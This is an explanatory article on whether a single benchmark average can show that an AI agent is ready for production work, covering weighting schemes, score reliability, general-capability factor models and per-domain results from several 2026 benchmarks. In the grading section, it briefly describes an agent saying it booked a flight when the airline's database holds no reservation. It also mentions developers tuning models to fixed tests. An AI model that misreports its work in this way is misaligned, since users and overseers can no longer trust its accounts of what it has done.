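# Can an average benchmark score show that an AI agent is ready for professional work?

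## What a benchmark average is and what "ready for production" means

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as files, a browser or a database. People compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with rules for grading the results. They usually publish an aggregate score, one number that summarises results over all the tasks. Companies read these scores when deciding what to buy. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute, says benchmark evaluations can inform decisions such as procurement and implementation but cannot meet every objective. Researchers disagree about whether an aggregate score can show that an agent is ready for professional work.

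Suppose a company is considering an agent for two jobs. The agent scored 64 out of 100, the best result in *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) on 94 tasks from seven companies. One job is résumé screening, where the agent reads 24 résumés for an internship and picks six people to interview. The other is purchasing, where it gets a spreadsheet of 2,000 electronic board cards with specifications and prices, plus a page of written requirements, and has to find a cheap selection that meets them. Whether a score of 64 justifies giving the agent both jobs, one or neither depends on what the testers ran, how they graded it and how they averaged the grades.

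### Agent and scaffold

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) counts a system as an agent if it works inside an interactive environment and repeatedly observes and acts. For example, an agent might open a file, read it, decide what to do next, do it, and look at the result. A language model cannot do this without a scaffold, such as Claude Code or Codex, which is software that gives the model tools and instructions and runs its steps.

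An agent's score measures the model and the scaffold working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, adds the stopping rule and the resource budget to what is being tested. On that view, a claim about the model alone needs a special design, such as testing each model in several scaffolds and each scaffold with several models. The 64 in the example is the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The same model scored 53 in Codex, so a company that plans to put the model into its own software cannot assume it will score 64 there.

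### From a graded task to an average

Grading starts with a single attempt at a single task. The grader can check what the agent wrote, the steps it took, or the state of the world afterwards, and these checks can give different results. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation.

When a task has no single correct answer, graders mark the output against a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted. For example, a market report might have to estimate the size of the market (weight 0.5), name the competitors (0.3) and cite sources (0.2). An agent that gets the size right, finds half the competitors and cites nothing earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65, or 65 out of 100. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the same report would earn zero because it doesn't fully meet every criterion.

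*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) applies the all-or-nothing rule to 555 customer-service and business tasks, and one of its cases shows why a company might want that rule. An agent placed a $15.50 order twice. Its reply to the customer, its actions and their sequence all passed. The failure appeared only in the stored records, where the loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155.

A program, a person or an AI judge, which is a language model that grades an agent's output, can do the marking. Programs are fast, cheap and repeatable, but Anthropic warns that they reject valid answers that do not match the expected pattern. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. An AI judge can grade free-form text at scale, but its verdicts vary from run to run and need calibrating against human ones. When Lu and colleagues had two experts and an AI judge mark the same 1,000 rubric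 points, the judge agreed with the stricter expert on 85.0% of them and with the more lenient expert on 89.7%. The two experts agreed with each other on 84.7%. By that measure, the judge was about as good as a second expert, though it leaned towards leniency.

Once every task has a score, averaging begins. Most benchmarks of professional work group their tasks into domains, meaning fields of work such as procurement or human resources. Lu and colleagues took theirs from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks they consist of. They first average the tasks within each domain and then average the six domain means:

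overall score = (S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₄ + S₅ + S₆) / 6

This is a domain-weighted average, in which every domain counts equally, however many tasks it has. In a task-weighted average, every task counts equally, so domains with more tasks have more influence. A hypothetical benchmark with 80 purchasing tasks and 20 résumé tasks, all graded pass or fail, shows how much the two averages can differ.

| | Purchasing (80 tasks) | Résumé screening (20 tasks) | Task-weighted average | Domain-weighted average |
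|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 68 passed (85%) | 7 passed (35%) | 75 | 60 |
| Agent B | 60 passed (75%) | 12 passed (60%) | 72 | 67.5 |

Agent A leads by three points on one average and trails by seven and a half on the other, and both averages are calculated correctly. With two domains, the gap between an agent's two averages is the larger domain's share of the tasks minus one half, multiplied by the difference between the domain scores. For Agent A, that is (0.8 − 0.5) × (85 − 35) = 15 points. The gap is zero if the agent does equally well in both domains or if both domains have the same number of tasks. *APEX-Agents* (2026) avoids the issue in the second way, by splitting its 480 tasks evenly over three jobs.

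On real benchmarks the effect is usually smaller than in the table. The 64.4 in the example would be about 66.8 if every task counted equally, because procurement, where the agent did well, has 23 tasks and human resources only 11. On CRM-Agent-Bench, the largest of the nine domains, customer support, is also the hardest, which lowers the task-weighted averages. The leading system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores 83.6 when tasks count equally and 87.4 when domains do. Second and third place also switch. Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 82.7 to 82.0 on the task-weighted average but trails it by 86.7 to 87.2 on the domain-weighted one. The switch matters little, since the task-weighted lead is four tasks out of 555 in a single run. In another field, *GENEB* (2026), a comparison of 40 genomic models, found a correlation of 0.988 between the rankings from the two averages.

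The right average depends on what a person wants to know. Lu and colleagues weight domains equally because they hold that readiness requires competence in all of them. A task-weighted average makes more sense when the mix of test tasks resembles the mix of work. A buyer may well need an average weighted by its own cases instead. If nine in ten of a company's cases are résumés, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, which give Agent A a score of 40 and Agent B a score of 61.5.

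### Ranking and level

People use the same benchmark average to decide three things: which of two agents is better, whether an agent is good enough, and whether it is good enough in every field where it will work. The first decision requires only a ranking. The second requires an absolute measure of how well the agent performs, and the third requires that measure for each field.

Changing a benchmark can leave the ranking of agents intact but shift their scores enough to alter which ones pass a fixed threshold. If harder tasks lower every agent's score by 20 points, the ranking stays the same, but a company that requires a score of 70 would now reject an agent that had scored 80. Huang found a smaller shift of this kind in AgentRewardBench, a collection of agents' attempts at web tasks with expert verdicts. Giving equal weight to the three component benchmarks that all four agents had attempted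 lowered every score, from 33.9 to 30.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 32.8 to 27.6 for GPT-4o, but didn't change the ranking. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, giving equal weight to each of the 12 code repositories changed some submissions' scores by as much as 12 points.

Statisticians have a formal version of the distinction. Generalizability theory studies how far a score from one set of test conditions would hold under other, equally acceptable conditions. It uses one coefficient for ranking and another for absolute levels, as *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains in a tutorial on language models as raters of learners' answers:

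generalizability coefficient = V / (V + relative error)

dependability coefficient = V / (V + absolute error)

For agents, V is the variance that comes from real differences between them. Relative error includes only what can change their ranking. Absolute error also includes whatever raises or lowers all the scores together, such as a harder batch of tasks or a stricter judge. If V is 60, relative error is 15, and shifts common to all agents add another 45 to absolute error, the coefficient is 60/75 = 0.8 for ranking and 60/120 = 0.5 for score levels. The test would then be decent evidence about which agent is better but poor evidence about whether either one meets a required standard.

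A rough ranking also takes few tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that rankings based on 15 tasks per benchmark had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking of models, at an estimated saving of 82% of the cost. This agreement does not show that the full ranking is correct. Submissions close together on a leaderboard often can't be ranked reliably. Among the ten submissions with the highest raw scores on SWE-bench Verified, Huang could establish a stable order for only five of the 45 possible pairs.

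An average is least useful for showing that an agent is good enough in every domain. Suppose six domains count equally and no score can exceed 100. The weakest domain cannot score above the average, but it can score far below it if the other five make up the difference. The lowest score compatible with an average M is 6M − 500, or zero where that is negative. For an average of 64 the formula gives −116, so the agent could in principle fail every task in one domain. The average has to exceed 83.3 to guarantee that the weakest domain scores above zero, and an average of 95 guarantees that it scores at least 70.

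### Readiness for a stated use

An AI agent is ready for production when it is good enough, for a stated use under stated conditions, to be worth giving real work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the data company Scale AI, defines this in terms a company can check. The agent must reach a required reliability on one particular workflow, with an acceptable amount of human oversight and at a tolerable cost. By this definition, knowing that an agent is right on 80% of cases isn't enough to determine whether it is ready. That also depends on whether anyone can identify the wrong 20% and send them to a person, and how much doing so adds to the cost.

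The effect of checking is easy to work out. Call the share of an agent's finished cases that go to a person for checking the review rate, and assume, generously, that the person corrects every error they see. Then

final accuracy = a + (1 − a) × c

where a is the agent's own accuracy and c is the share of its errors that land in the reviewed pile. With a at 0.8 and a review rate of one half, choosing cases at random catches half the errors and brings accuracy to 0.9. If the company can tell which cases are doubtful, so that the reviewed half contains three quarters of the errors, accuracy reaches 0.95 for the same hours of human work. The agent's benchmark score is 80 in both cases.

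Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, reports that most agents cannot tell which tasks they will get right and which they will fail. It also states that 90% accuracy may be enough for work with a person in the loop but inadequate for full automation. A plain success rate also doesn't show how serious errors are, because it counts a result in the wrong format and a deleted production database as one failure each.

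The company's two jobs, résumé screening and purchasing, differ in how easily someone can check the agent's work. A hiring expert told Lu and colleagues that a person gets through 20 résumés in an hour. Rereading all 24 would therefore take 72 minutes, so the agent would save no time. Rereading only the six it picked takes 18 minutes and catches a bad pick, but misses any good candidate among the other 18. Purchasing is easier to check because a program can compare an order with the budget and the written specification, and a buyer can approve it before any money is spent, though the program will still miss requirements that nobody wrote down. The same level of performance might therefore be enough for purchasing with an approval step but too low for unattended screening. A usable claim of readiness has to specify the agent and its scaffold, the work, the errors the company can tolerate,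 who checks what, and the cost of the whole arrangement.

Researchers fall into roughly three camps on how much a score can show about whether an agent is ready for production. Some hold that scores in different fields rise and fall together, so one good aggregate score provides most of what anyone can learn about an agent. Others say that only results by domain are adequate, and point out that the agent with 64 overall scored 83 in procurement and 36 in human resources. The third camp holds that no score of an agent alone, even one per domain, can show that it is ready, because a company deploys an agent together with the people who check it and has to test the two together.

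## The case for trusting a single score

The argument for a single score starts from the fact that AI models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, takes this as a sign of "a common factor driving AI capabilities".

### How closely scores agree

Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks two at a time using rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A coding test therefore predicts a model's ranking on a maths test almost as well as another maths test does.

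Few of those benchmarks resemble office work. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) included four that come closer, covering professional documents, command-line tasks, banking workflows, and other tasks with tools. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently and runs them all in the same software. Of 421 configurations (each a model at one setting of reasoning effort), 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average, and the work-like tests correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another.

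Zhu then calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as any one number can. It accounted for 79.4%. That share follows almost directly from the correlations. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, then

share of the first component = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With 12 benchmarks and r at 0.79, the formula gives 81%. Unrelated benchmarks would give 1/12, or 8%.

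Other researchers have found similar shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) found that one factor explained 81.5% across 83 models and six kinds of creative task. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reported the lowest figure, with the first component capturing about half the variance. It covered a wider mix of tests, including video and computer use, and filled in missing scores with estimates.

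Researchers disagree about how many smaller factors exist alongside the large one. Zhu's main statistical rule kept one factor. *From Benchmarks to Skills*, by Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, applied a more permissive rule to 60 models and 44 benchmarks and kept eight.

### What an average adds

Luck strongly affects an agent's score in a domain with few tasks. The benchmark behind the score of 64 in the earlier example has 94 tasks, but only 11 are in human resources. If an agent would pass 64% of such tasks in the long run, its score on 11 tasks would have a standard error (the typical distance from the true value) of √(0.64 × 0.36 / 11) = 0.145, or 14.5 points. On 94 tasks, the standard error would be about 5 points.

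If ability is mostly general, results from other fields even improve the estimate for the weak one. An agent might score 40 on that field's 11 tasks while its results elsewhere predict 60, with a typical error of 10 points. The best combination weights each figure by the inverse of its squared error, which gives the measured score 32% of the weight and the prediction 68%. The combined estimate is about 54, closer to the prediction than to the measured score.

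A breakdown also gives vendors more numbers to choose from. If the agent that passes 64% were equally good in six fields with 11 tasks each, its best field score would average about 82% through luck alone. A vendor who advertised that score would overstate the agent's ability by about 18 points. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses the same tests and weights for every model. Epoch AI uses some scores that developers report about their own models, and acknowledges that developers may select flattering ones. It offsets this with its own tests and with independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. Neither safeguard stops a developer from training a model to do well on the fixed tests.

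For a buyer, the most useful claim is that a general score predicts results on tests an agent has not taken. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its results from the plain average of the other 11. For the four work-like benchmarks, this average explained 77% of the differences between models, compared with 46% for release date and model scale. Using three factors instead of the average raised the figure to 81%. However, the test was somewhat easy because Zhu did not hide all four work-like benchmarks together, so the other three were still among the 11 used for prediction.

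In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with over three quarters of the combinations missing. They predicted each model's other scores from five known ones, with a median error of 3.93 points. Those five tests cover science questions, general knowledge, programming contests and visual puzzles, and none of them tests an agent on office work. The median error using five scores was 4.83 points for 27 models newer than the data used to make the predictions.

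### One ability, two levels

An equation makes the position precise enough to test:

score of agent m in domain d = a_d + b_d × ability_m + remainder

Ability is the agent's general level, on a scale where the average agent has 0. a_d is the average agent's score in domain d, so it is high where tasks are easy or grading is lenient. b_d is the number of points that one more unit of ability adds in that domain. The remainder covers luck and any special strength or weakness the agent has in that domain. *AI Cartography* (2026) formulates a strict version in which the remainder is only measurement error. A defender of single scores can accept some specialisation, as long as the remainders are small compared with the score differences due to ability.

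The correlation between two domains depends on the b terms and the remainders. It does not depend on the a terms, because adding the same number to every agent's score in a domain leaves the agents exactly as far apart as before. Take four hypothetical agents with no remainders at all:

| Agent | Ability | Purchasing (65 + 10 × ability) | Résumé screening (15 + 10 × ability) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
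| P | 2 | 85 | 35 | 60 |
| Q | 1 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| R | 0 | 65 | 15 | 40 |
| S | −1 | 55 | 5 | 30 |

Scores in the two domains correlate perfectly, and one factor explains all the variance. Agent P is the best choice for both jobs, yet it scores 85 in one and 35 in the other, résumé screening. If a_d for résumé screening were 60 instead of 15, P would score 80 there and the correlation would still be 1.

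Factor analysis cannot reveal such a gap, because the usual method removes it at the start by rescaling every benchmark to a mean of zero, as Zhu did. The 79.4% therefore measures how models differ from one another, and it would be the same if every model had scored 40 points lower on half the tests.

Real benchmarks show the same pattern. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on two of them in February 2026. The model scored 30% on APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects.

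This narrows the claim about untested fields. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could predict scores to within a few points because they had other models' results on each benchmark, which showed how hard it was. A company may have no such results for its own résumé screening. In that case, a general score suggests which agent will do the job best, but not whether it will score 85 or 35.

### The Epoch and Artificial Analysis indexes

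The straight-line equation breaks down near the ends of the scale. An agent would need an ability of 7 to score 85 in résumé screening, and at that ability the purchasing formula gives an impossible 135. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, uses an S-shaped curve instead:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or computing power, according to its *Methodology*. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so Epoch AI can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

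This is the one-factor model in another form. Written as log-odds (the logarithm of the expected score divided by the expected shortfall), the curve becomes the line −αD + αC, so −αD corresponds to a_d and α to b_d. With a slope of 0.1 in both domains, a difficulty gap of about 24 index points is enough for the same agent to score 85 in one and 35 in the other. Gaps of this kind exist between real benchmarks. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, with an index of about 150, scored 91% on a mock school maths contest and 27% on FrontierMath, a much harder maths benchmark.

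*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the method on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The paper assumes a single capability number for simplicity, and says that this assumption is "of course not the case". The combined index still explained 85% of the variation, on a logarithmic scale, in the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate, which was not used to fit the index. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Epoch AI does not offer the index as a measure of absolute performance. Its guidance calls index values "meaningless by themselves" and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its field.

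The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Artificial Analysis claims more for its index than Epoch AI does for its own. It calls the index more useful for comparing language models "than any other metric in existence today", but adds that it may not fit every use.

This index partly measures how a model compares with other models, so a score of 50 does not mean that the model completed half the work. The evaluation of long office projects, worth 15% of the total, starts as an Elo rating, which is based largely on head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a model level with GPT-5.5 at medium effort gets 25 points out of 100 by construction. Another component, worth 5%, covers finance, human resources, marketing, operations,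 sales and support. If these six fields have equal numbers of tasks, an agent that failed everything in human resources would lose less than one point on the index.

Scores also change with new versions of the index. On version 4.0, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 and GPT-5.5 scored 60, according to a copy of the table in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026). On version 4.1, both scored five points lower, at 56 and 55 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but their order stayed the same.

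Artificial Analysis also publishes separate indexes for six fields, including law, finance and healthcare. These mostly reweight the same tests, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*. For example, the test of long office projects makes up 25% of the legal index and 30% of the finance index. Any agreement between the two is therefore partly due to shared tests, and is weak evidence that an agent good at finance will also be good at law.

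### Agreement among the leading models

A company choosing an agent usually compares a few of the best, while the published correlations cover much wider groups of models. Epoch AI raises this objection to its own figures. One of its benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

The one-factor model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose differences in ability contribute a variance A to the scores in each of two domains, and the remainders contribute R. Then

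correlation between the domains = A / (A + R)

With A at 79 and R at 21, the correlation is 0.79. If the leading agents' abilities are spread half as widely as the whole group's, A falls to a quarter of its value while R stays the same, and the correlation drops to 0.48. If they are spread a third as widely, the correlation is 0.29.

The choice of models seems to matter, but how much is uncertain. When Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark and repeated the factor analysis, the first factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The uncertainty interval for this change ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so the effect could be nil or very large. The rule for deciding how many factors to keep still kept one. But models released around the same time can differ greatly in ability, so removing the time trend is a milder test than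 looking only at the leading models.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) splits models by period and applies the same four tests to each group. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. The tests can therefore agree closely even when the models were released within about a year of each other. The drop to 64% doesn't prove that agreement declined, because the later group is too small. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

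*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found a sharper reversal. A maths test and a reasoning test correlated at about +0.5 across 4,576 models, but at −0.64 in a curated subset of 188, where models better at one test tended to be worse at the other. Sha and Zhao attribute the positive correlation to model size, since large models beat small ones on both tests. The negative correlation may be peculiar to that subset. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.72 between a coding test and a science test among 34 leading models from ten companies. But the coding scores of the models released since 2025 ran from 42 to 81, a far wider range than a buyer's final candidates would have.

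There is little evidence about the top-ranked models. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of agents doing research on the inner workings of AI models, compared its ranking of four leading models with that of the Artificial Analysis index. The rank correlation was 0.8, with one pair of neighbours swapped. A random order would match the index at least that well one time in six.

### Why the cause of the agreement matters

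Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why benchmark scores rise together. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a better model is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them at once. Benchmark results look much the same in both worlds, but only the deep explanation gives a reason to expect a high general score to carry over to work that no developer has prepared for.

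A little evidence supports the contingent world. After the general component, Epoch AI found a second, borderline component that separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. It gives high weight to tests of agents in a simulated company and on a computer desktop, and negative weight to video and advanced maths. Epoch AI interprets it as a result of Anthropic's focus on agents. Agent tasks, which matter most to a company buying an agent, are therefore among those that a general score doesn't fully capture.

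Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested 35 configurations on routine work with files, spreadsheets and databases. Newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat their predecessors, although standard benchmarks generally ranked them higher. All but one configuration used models with downloadable weights, and Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of such models tune them more heavily to benchmarks. The result is therefore more of a reason to doubt benchmark scores for those models than for the best commercial agents.

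### Shortlisting and readiness

A general score can still narrow a long list of candidates, provided the buyer allows for its error. In Zhu's test, the average of the other benchmarks predicted the score on a work-like benchmark with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If scores in a field have a standard deviation of 15 points, that error is about 7 points for one agent. For the difference between two agents, it is about 10 points (7 × √2) if their errors are independent. If the errors also follow a normal distribution, an agent predicted to lead by 2 points would be better 58% of the time, and one predicted to lead by 10 points would be better 84% of the time. A buyer comparing two agents who drops one only when it is predicted to trail by at least 17 points would drop the better agent less than one time in twenty.

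The general score doesn't provide enough information to decide whether any agent on the shortlist is good enough. Brand and Burnham expect real usefulness to increase alongside progress on benchmarks of economic value, but they argue that even high scores would not imply the automation of whole jobs, because the benchmark tasks are well defined and largely self-contained.

To turn a general score into an expected level, a company needs a_d and b_d for its own work. In the table above, running agents R and S on the company's résumés would give 15 and 5, which is enough to draw the line and predict 35 for agent P without testing it. In practice, the company would need more agents, more tasks, or a direct test of agent P, because real agents have remainders and small samples are noisy.

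## The case for reporting results by domain

A general score can rank agents, but a company also needs to know how well an agent does each kind of work, so supporters of reporting by domain want benchmarks to publish those results. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, argued for this before agents were in wide commercial use. They cite a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Its accuracy would have been much higher on a test with only light-skinned faces, so the 90% depended partly on the mix of photographs.

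BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks for language models, gives understanding sports the same weight as causal reasoning in its overall score. Burnell and colleagues recommend breaking results down by any features of the work that affect performance, and publishing the result for every test item so that others can make their own breakdowns. They cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results.

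Lu and colleagues used AlphaEval, the April 2026 benchmark that produced the score of 64, to apply the argument to agents that companies can buy. They concluded that "no single aggregate score captures production readiness".

### From a company's request to a test task

Most benchmarks start from finished work, such as a software repair whose solution is already public. Lu and colleagues started from what seven companies wanted agents to do, and spent about a month with each. The companies often left most of the difficulty out of their first descriptions. A clinical data company asked for help converting Word documents to JSON, a structured text format. In meetings, the researchers learned that the agent would have to identify the phases of a clinical trial, extract the rules that trigger each step, match them to fields on a form and check the constraints.

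The researchers and each company then chose a part of the work that was small enough to test but still useful. Where possible, they used real business decisions as reference answers, such as the list of applicants a company had chosen to interview. The researchers left gaps in the instructions because written requirements usually have them, and revised the tasks with each company over three or four rounds. Several companies raised their standards during the project as agents improved, so a score of 64 is measured against what those companies wanted at the time.

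By the researchers' estimate, the 94 tasks would take professionals 2,420 hours.

### How each domain is scored

The six domains differ in the work and in how the benchmark grades it. The last two columns cover all 14 combinations of model and scaffold that the researchers tested.

| Domain | Tasks | Typical task | Main method of grading | Mean score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology research | 11 | Report on AI start-ups | AI judge with a weighted rubric | 62.0 | 48.4–76.4 |
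| Procurement and operations | 23 | Find the cheapest set of electronic cards that meets the requirements | Program checks requirements and cost | 61.7 | 30.9–88.1 |
| Software engineering | 11 | Build a poetry app from a 200-line specification | Automated browser tries out the app | 56.3 | 42.0–71.0 |
| Finance and investment | 22 | Write a market report from a start-up's business plan | AI judge and checks of structure | 55.8 | 38.6–70.4 |
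| Healthcare and life sciences | 16 | Calculate the dates of patients' visits in a trial | AI judge and numerical checks | 38.6 | 27.9–50.1 |
| Human resources | 11 | Choose six of 24 applicants to interview | Comparison with the company's real choices | 30.0 | 20.2–38.9 |

The human resources grade is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the agent's picks that the company also chose) with recall (the share of the company's choices that the agent found):

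F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the company also chose six people, the score is the number of matching names divided by six. An average of 36% then means about two matches out of six, while the sample task's pass mark of 60% requires four. How bad that is depends on what random picks and human recruiters would score.

The core procurement tasks are pass or fail, while an app or a report can earn partial credit. A score of 60 can mean that an agent fully solved six tasks in ten, or that it did 60% of the work on every task. The difference matters to a company that has to finish or redo the agent's incomplete work.

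The AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the models tested, and AI judges sometimes favour their own output. Such bias cannot fully explain its high scores, because the model also came first in human resources, where the grading compares names on a list.

### What the agents scored

Lu and colleagues ran six models in four scaffolds: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. They tested 14 of the 24 possible pairs, choosing ones that were common in practice and leaving out the rest because of the cost. The best pair took an average of 14 minutes per task. These seven pairs show the main patterns:

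| Scaffold and model | Human resources | Healthcare | Finance | Software | Procurement | Research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 35.91 | 50.06 | 70.35 | 70.95 | 83.35 | 75.82 | 64.41 |
| Cursor, Opus 4.6 | 38.91 | 44.06 | 67.10 | 64.77 | 88.09 | 68.18 | 61.85 |
| GitHub Copilot, GPT-5.2 | 32.00 | 30.69 | 63.39 | 61.07 | 74.04 | 68.27 | 54.91 |
| Codex, Opus 4.6 | 32.18 | 36.81 | 45.99 | 54.74 | 79.00 | 72.00 | 53.45 |
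| Claude Code, Gemini 3 Pro | 26.73 | 39.88 | 54.68 | 59.47 | 65.39 | 58.55 | 50.78 |
| Claude Code, GLM-5 | 31.91 | 38.88 | 51.18 | 52.46 | 66.43 | 51.36 | 48.70 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.2 | 26.55 | 27.94 | 38.64 | 55.08 | 40.22 | 48.36 | 39.47 |

The best pair scored 47 points higher in procurement than in human resources. That is almost twice the 25-point gap between the best and worst averages. All 14 pairs scored below their own average in human resources, so a company could not have avoided this weakness by picking a different agent from the list.

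Opus 4.6 scored 11 points lower on average in Codex than in Claude Code. The drop was 24 points in finance, 16 in software, 13 in healthcare, and only about 4 in each of the other domains. The average therefore understates the loss for an investment firm and overstates it for a purchasing department.

Lu and colleagues say that the scaffold matters as much as the model, but it made a large difference to only two of the five models that ran in more than one scaffold. One of the two, GPT-5.2, averaged 15 points higher in GitHub Copilot than in Claude Code. On one research task it scored 0.4 in Codex and zero in Claude Code, which they attribute to Codex's instructions encouraging it to search harder. The other three models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each ran in two scaffolds, and their averages differed by little more than a point. Swapping models within Claude Code changed the average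 by up to 25 points.

Newer models have replaced the six that the researchers tested, so a current agent might no longer score 36 in human resources. But large gaps between domains remain. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on business workflows. Its 14 main models succeeded on an average of 58.81% of attempts in retail and 33.18% in car insurance. Claude Opus 5 led overall but scored only 49.95% in booking. In *AGORA* (2026), which tests reasoning over collections of workplace documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score but also the widest gap between its best and worst domains, at 30.97 points. Weaker models had narrower gaps only because they did badly in every domain.

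*OmniaBench* (2026), which compares four models across ten domains, also recommends reporting more than a single overall score. On CRM-Agent-Bench, Banerjee and colleagues found that all sixteen models did worse in customer support than overall.

### Weighting the scores for one company

A breakdown by domain lets a company replace the benchmark's weights with its own. For example, two hypothetical firms evaluating Claude Code with Opus 4.6 might have different mixes of work. At a recruitment firm, 80% of the cases are résumé screening and 20% are technology research. At a purchasing firm, 80% are procurement and 20% are finance.

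recruitment firm: 0.8 × 35.91 + 0.2 × 75.82 = 43.9

purchasing firm: 0.8 × 83.35 + 0.2 × 70.35 = 80.8

The published average of 64.41 is about 20 points too high for the recruitment firm and 16 too low for the purchasing firm. If the purchasing firm required a score of 70 and relied on the average, it would reject an agent that met its standard.

Cursor with Opus 4.6 scores highest of the 14 pairs for both firms, with 44.8 for recruitment and 83.9 for purchasing, and Claude Code with the same model is within about three points each time. In this example, reweighting greatly affects whether a firm should deploy an agent at all but has very little effect on which one it should choose.

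Many companies have little besides benchmark scores to judge an AI agent by. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Only three had a structured test set with automated grading, and seven had no explicit criteria for judging their product. Seventeen had low confidence that a model update or a change to the instructions had made the product better.

### Weighting by dollars

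Lu and colleagues also weight the domains by what the work would cost if people did it. A language model estimates the hours for each task, experts in the field correct the estimate, and the researchers multiply the hours by a wage and by 1.3 to cover benefits. They then multiply the total for each domain by the agent's score there:

value delivered = sum of (domain score / 100 × cost of human labour in that domain)

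All 94 tasks together are worth $154,000 to $231,000. Software accounts for about 40% of that value, finance 32%, procurement 13%, research 9%, healthcare 4% and human resources 1%. By this measure, the best pair delivers $110,000 to $165,000, or about 71.5% of the total.

In the paper's main example, two agents rank differently by average score and by the value they deliver. Codex with Opus 4.6 has the higher average, 53.45 against 50.78 for Claude Code with Gemini 3 Pro. But the Gemini agent delivers more value, $89,000 against $86,000 at the lower wage estimates. It delivers about $4,300 more than the Opus agent in finance and $2,900 more in software, but $2,800 less in procurement and $2,000 less in research.

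This effect is small. Of the 91 possible comparisons between the 14 pairs, only three reverse, all between neighbours in the ranking. The top four stay in the same order, and the rank correlation between the two lists is 0.99. A buyer using the dollar ranking instead of the plain average would nearly always have made the same choice.

The dollar totals also depend on the assumption that partial success has partial value. Suppose an agent writes two reports worth $1,000 each, both score 60, but the client accepts nothing below 70. The method credits the agent with $1,200, although the client would pay nothing. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of freelance jobs, avoids this by counting a job's payment only when the agent's submission succeeds.

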